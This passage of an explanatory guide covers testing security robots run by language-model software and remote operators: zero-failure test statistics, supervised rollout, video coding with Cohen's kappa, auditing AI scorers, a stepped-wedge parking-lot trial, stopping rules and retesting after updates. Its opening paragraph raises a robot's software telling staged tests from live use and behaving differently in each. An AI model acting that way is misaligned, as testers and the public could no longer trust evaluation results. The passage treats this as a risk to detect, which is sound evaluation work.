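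Testers can remove some of these clues by using real background noise and mixing test scenes into ordinary shifts. They can also compare the robot's behavior in tests with its logs from live use. If the software recommends calling police in 2 percent of staged encounters but 10 percent of similar real ones, they need to find out why. These steps don't prove that a model can't distinguish tests from live use, so hard limits are safer in fixed code, which applies them the same way in both.

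Operators also behave better when they know someone is watching, so they need unannounced tests too. These tests can be dangerous, because a passerby who sees an actor with a knife may call the police. The buyer should use a harmless object, tell dispatchers in advance, and keep someone on site who can stop the test.

### Why 30,000 encounters without a failure

Passing every test scenario is weak evidence that rare failures won't occur. Suppose the buyer wants to be 95 percent confident that the robot wrongfully uses force in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. For this robot, force includes touching, blocking or cornering anyone.

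If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no wrongful force in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The buyer needs enough encounters that a robot with a rate of one in 10,000 would get through them all without a failure only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

Dividing 3 by a failure rate gives the approximate number of tests, all without a failure, needed to show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is lower. For example, 300 staged tests without a failure show only that the rate is below about 1 percent in situations like those tested.

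A buyer can plan a longer test that allows for one wrongful use of force in about 47,000 encounters, or two in about 63,000. The buyer has to choose the length beforehand, because a vendor who is allowed to extend the test after each failure has too many chances to pass.

Twenty robots with ten encounters a night each would reach 30,000 encounters in 150 nights, but most of those people would only be walking past. If one encounter in 100 involves someone holding an object that could be a weapon, the 30,000 would include 300 of these situations, which matter most. Even if the robots made no mistakes in those 300, their failure rate in such situations could be as high as 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 3 million encounters overall, or 41 years at the same pace.

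The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every wrongful use of force. If reviewers catch only half of them, 30,000 encounters with no recorded wrongful use of force support an upper limit of two in 10,000. The buyer also learns less from encounters with the same few regulars in one parking lot than from encounters with 30,000 different people.

Even the original target of one wrongful use of force per 10,000 encounters may be too lax. At 200 encounters a night, it would allow one about every 50 nights. That could be tolerable if "force" means briefly blocking someone's path, but not if it includes using pepper gel.

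### Supervised use

The software should control as little as possible in its first real encounters. For several weeks, human guards can deal with people as usual while the software records what it would have done. Reviewers then look at every case where the software would have acted differently from the guard. An alert system can be tested the same way, with its alerts going to reviewers but not to principals or police. If a reviewer sees a real gun, they call 911 at once.

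This stage is good at finding false alarms, but it has the same weakness as body-camera footage. If the software recommended moving the robot closer and the guard stayed back, nobody can know how the person would have reacted to the robot.

Next, the robot can move and speak through its operator while a guard stands nearby with a stop button. The guard's presence may calm or provoke people, so these encounters are still not a fair sample of the robot working alone. If the guard presses the button, the buyer can't count that encounter as failure-free, because the robot might otherwise have blocked or touched someone.

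The operator should work without a guard on site only after that, and should control only one robot at first. The buyer should set the condition for each step in advance. For example, it could require 3,000 supervised encounters without a breach of a hard limit, which would mean that breaches probably occur in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters.

### Scoring encounters from video

Someone has to decide from the recordings whether the robot or its operator broke a rule, which researchers call coding. They write a list of questions with precise definitions, train several people to answer them, and have at least two people score the same videos independently. Some questions take little judgment, such as how many seconds the operator waited, but others take more, such as whether a sentence was a threat.

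Coders can seem to agree more than they really do. Suppose two people look for threats in 100 encounters. Both find one in 4 encounters, neither finds one in 90, and they disagree about 6, with each coder alone reporting a threat in 3. They agree on 94 percent of the encounters, but threats are so rare that they would agree on about 87 percent by chance. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

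kappa = (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.54

The coders' kappa of 0.54 is only moderate agreement, since 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. At least one coder saw a threat in 10 encounters, but the coders agreed on only 4 of those. They need a clearer definition of a threat and more practice before the trial starts.

Kroner and Schafer (2022) write in *A Three-Step Reliability Strategy Applied to Police-Worn Body Camera Footage* that people often draw strong conclusions from body-camera video without checking its reliability. They also note that the video doesn't show the officer wearing the camera. Similarly, a robot's own camera may not show that the robot has parked across the only exit. The buyer therefore needs a fixed camera that shows the entire lot.

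Coders' views can affect the results too. *Systematic Social Observation of Police-Citizen Encounters* (Worden, Holladay and colleagues, 2025) used 2,071 encounters in Albany, New York, to examine how well coders agreed, whether the selection of encounters was biased, and how coders' outlooks influenced their coding. A buyer should run the same checks.

In *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) show how much ratings can depend on the choice of coders. They asked 27 people to rate respect in Los Angeles traffic stops on a five-point scale. Whether a coder had worked in law enforcement, had been arrested or incarcerated, or had neither experience significantly predicted the ratings, but age, gender and race did not. Coders who had worked in law enforcement gave drivers an average of 3.97, compared with 3.65 from coders with neither experience.

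Only two of the 27 had been arrested or incarcerated, so the study can't show how such people generally see traffic stops. But it gives a buyer good reason to recruit coders from several groups and report their scores separately. If former officers consider the robot polite and people who have been arrested find it threatening, an average score would hide the problem.

### Checking an automated scorer

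Watching 30,000 encounters would take a lot of work, so a vendor will probably offer to score them with AI. Jefferys and colleagues also recommend automated analysis of body-camera footage to measure what officers do. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) reports that earlier researchers used language software to evaluate a communication course for traffic stops and found that officers became more professional.

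Detecting rare uses of force is harder than scoring speech for politeness. Gupta's team, which included four people from Axon, tested AI descriptions of one-minute police clips. Human reviewers judged 86 to 91 percent of the statements accurate, but the most complete system mentioned only about 64 percent of the major events, and the most accurate one mentioned about 55 percent. An automated report could therefore contain only accurate statements and still omit a use of force, such as a shove.

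The systems processed one frame per second, so they could miss a quick push. They also mixed up people's features and often couldn't distinguish the officer's speech from that of someone off camera. A robot could avoid some of the confusion about who is speaking by recording the operator's microphone separately.

To check an automated scorer, people have to review some of the encounters in which it found nothing wrong. Suppose it clears 10,000 encounters and reviewers examine 300 of them at random. If they find no missed force, the scorer could still have missed force in up to about 1 percent of the 10,000, or 100 encounters. The buyer should also compare the scorer's results with complaints, 911 calls and ambulance records. In Golazizian's study, the AI predicted some groups' ratings of officers much more closely than others', so the check should also cover each group of coders.

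### A field trial in 60 parking lots

A safe robot may still do nothing to reduce force. To test whether robots reduce it, a security company with 60 similar parking lots could use a stepped-wedge design, as Louisville's researchers did. The company would randomly divide the lots into six groups of ten. For the first two months, every lot would keep its usual guards. Another group would then get robots every two months, so all 60 lots would have them for the last two months of the 14-month trial.

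The trial assigns robots by parking lot to limit spillover, so the company shouldn't move guards between lots that have robots and lots still waiting for them. Researchers should count a lot as having its robot from the scheduled date, even if the machine is in for repairs, because breakdowns are part of the results a buyer would get.

The main outcome should be all force that a guard, an officer or the robot uses against members of the public in encounters that begin on the lot. Secondary outcomes would include injuries to anyone, calls to police, complaints, and whether people who needed medical help got it.

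How much such a trial can prove depends on how many injuries are expected. The 14 months include 420 lot-months without robots and 420 with them. Suppose each lot normally has one use of force a month and one injury every ten months. The buyer should replace these invented rates with rates from its own records.

| Outcome | Expected without robots | Needed to detect a 20% reduction | Needed to detect a 50% reduction |
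|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of force | 420 | About 350 | 47 |
| Injuries | 42 | About 350 | 47 |

By the formula used earlier for deaths, the trial could just about detect a 20 percent reduction in force, but it might miss even a halving of injuries. The formula overstates the trial's ability to detect these changes because it ignores differences between lots and the adjustment for changes over time that a stepped-wedge trial needs. A statistician should simulate the whole trial using the sites' past records before anyone buys the 60 robots.

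An alert system needs a slightly different trial. The software could run silently at every school from the start and send alerts beyond the research team only when a school's turn comes. Researchers could then compare what police did when alerts were sent with what they did when similar alerts were withheld. But a single district safety office might serve every school and change how it works once alerts begin at the first ones, so it would be better to introduce alerts one whole district at a time. Real attacks are far too rare for the trial to show that the alerts save lives.

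### When to stop the trial

Every robot should shut down immediately after certain events, including any wrongful use of force and any serious injury that a robot may have contributed to. They should stay off until an independent panel decides what happened and whether the same fault could recur.

A gradual increase in injuries is harder to spot. After eight months, the lots with robots would have accumulated 120 lot-months, with 12 injuries expected if the robots make no difference. A limit of 20 injuries would usually miss a 50 percent increase, because the count would reach 20 only about 35 percent of the time if the robots had increased injuries by that much. By chance alone, it would reach 20 about 2 percent of the time.

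With a limit of 17, the panel would catch that increase about 62 percent of the time, with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. The lower limit is better because the first response is only a pause and a review, and parking lots that worked without robots before can do so again for a few weeks.

Neither the vendor nor the security company should choose the panel. The panel should include a statistician, an emergency doctor, and people who use the parking lots, and it should get the records directly. Before the first robot arrives, the researchers should publish the outcomes they will measure and the rules for stopping the trial. The contract should let them publish the results even if the robot fails. Otherwise, buyers will hear mostly about the trials that went well.

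### How a bad result could look like a success

As in the police trials, some uses of force may go unreported, and the robot's camera may be pointing away from the incident. Researchers can find some of these cases in ambulance records and complaints. They can also find some through short interviews with people who encountered the robot, if the invitation comes from someone other than the security company.

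A robot that uses no force itself could also lead to more force by calling the police. Suppose guards used force in 20 of 1,000 encounters. The robot then handles 1,000 encounters without touching anyone but calls police to 100 of them, and officers use force in 25. The vendor could truthfully say that its robot used no force, although people on the site experienced more of it. Researchers should follow each case until the person has left and the officers have finished, and count injuries to officers as well.

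Changes in the number of encounters can mislead in either direction:

| Measure | Guards | Robot with fewer encounters | Robot with more encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Uses of force | 20 | 12 | 40 |
| Force per encounter | 2% | 2.4% | 1% |

A vendor could advertise the middle column as a 40 percent reduction in total force, although each encounter became slightly more likely to end in force. It could advertise the last column as a 50 percent reduction in force per encounter, although twice as many people experienced force. The trial should report both the total and the rate per encounter.

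Fewer encounters may be a benefit if guards used to bother people for no reason. They may also mean that nobody helped a man who collapsed behind a store, or that visitors disliked the robot and went elsewhere. To tell which of these happened, researchers need to look at calls for help, visitor numbers, and the use of force in the surrounding streets.

### Testing again after every update

The 30,000 encounters are evidence only about the software version the robots were running at the time. If 20 robots have 6,000 encounters a month and the vendor changes the software monthly, no version will reach 30,000. A buyer can't require the full count after every map correction, but it shouldn't accept a new language model based on the old one's record.

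The contract could sort updates by what they affect. A change to the battery display might need only a short check. A change to how the robot recognizes objects, moves near people or suggests words should require repeating the scenario tests, with some new secret ones included. A change in staffing, such as asking each operator to watch five robots instead of one, should also require this. If the language model runs on another company's servers, the vendor has to keep using the same version until the buyer has tested the next one.

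Saved recordings make retesting less work. Testers can run 30,000 old encounters through the old and new versions of the system and review only those where the recommendations differ. If there are 200 of these, a small team can watch them all in a few days. But the people in the recordings can't react to the new version's choices, so testers can see what changed but not whether it led to better outcomes. Under the parking-lot requirement, most video must also be deleted after 90 days, so the buyer would need a separate, tightly controlled set of recordings and a clear rule about who may use it.

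The vendor should then install the update on a few randomly chosen robots and leave the rest unchanged for comparison. With 2 of the 20 robots updated, the new version would have about 600 encounters in a month. If none involved wrongful force, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 200. A trial of this size is large enough to catch a serious fault before it reaches the other 18 robots, but far too small to show that the new version is as safe as the old one. The buyer should keep the old version ready to reinstall. It should also keep reviewing a random sample of encounters even when the software has not changed, because winter coats and early darkness can make last summer's results out of date.
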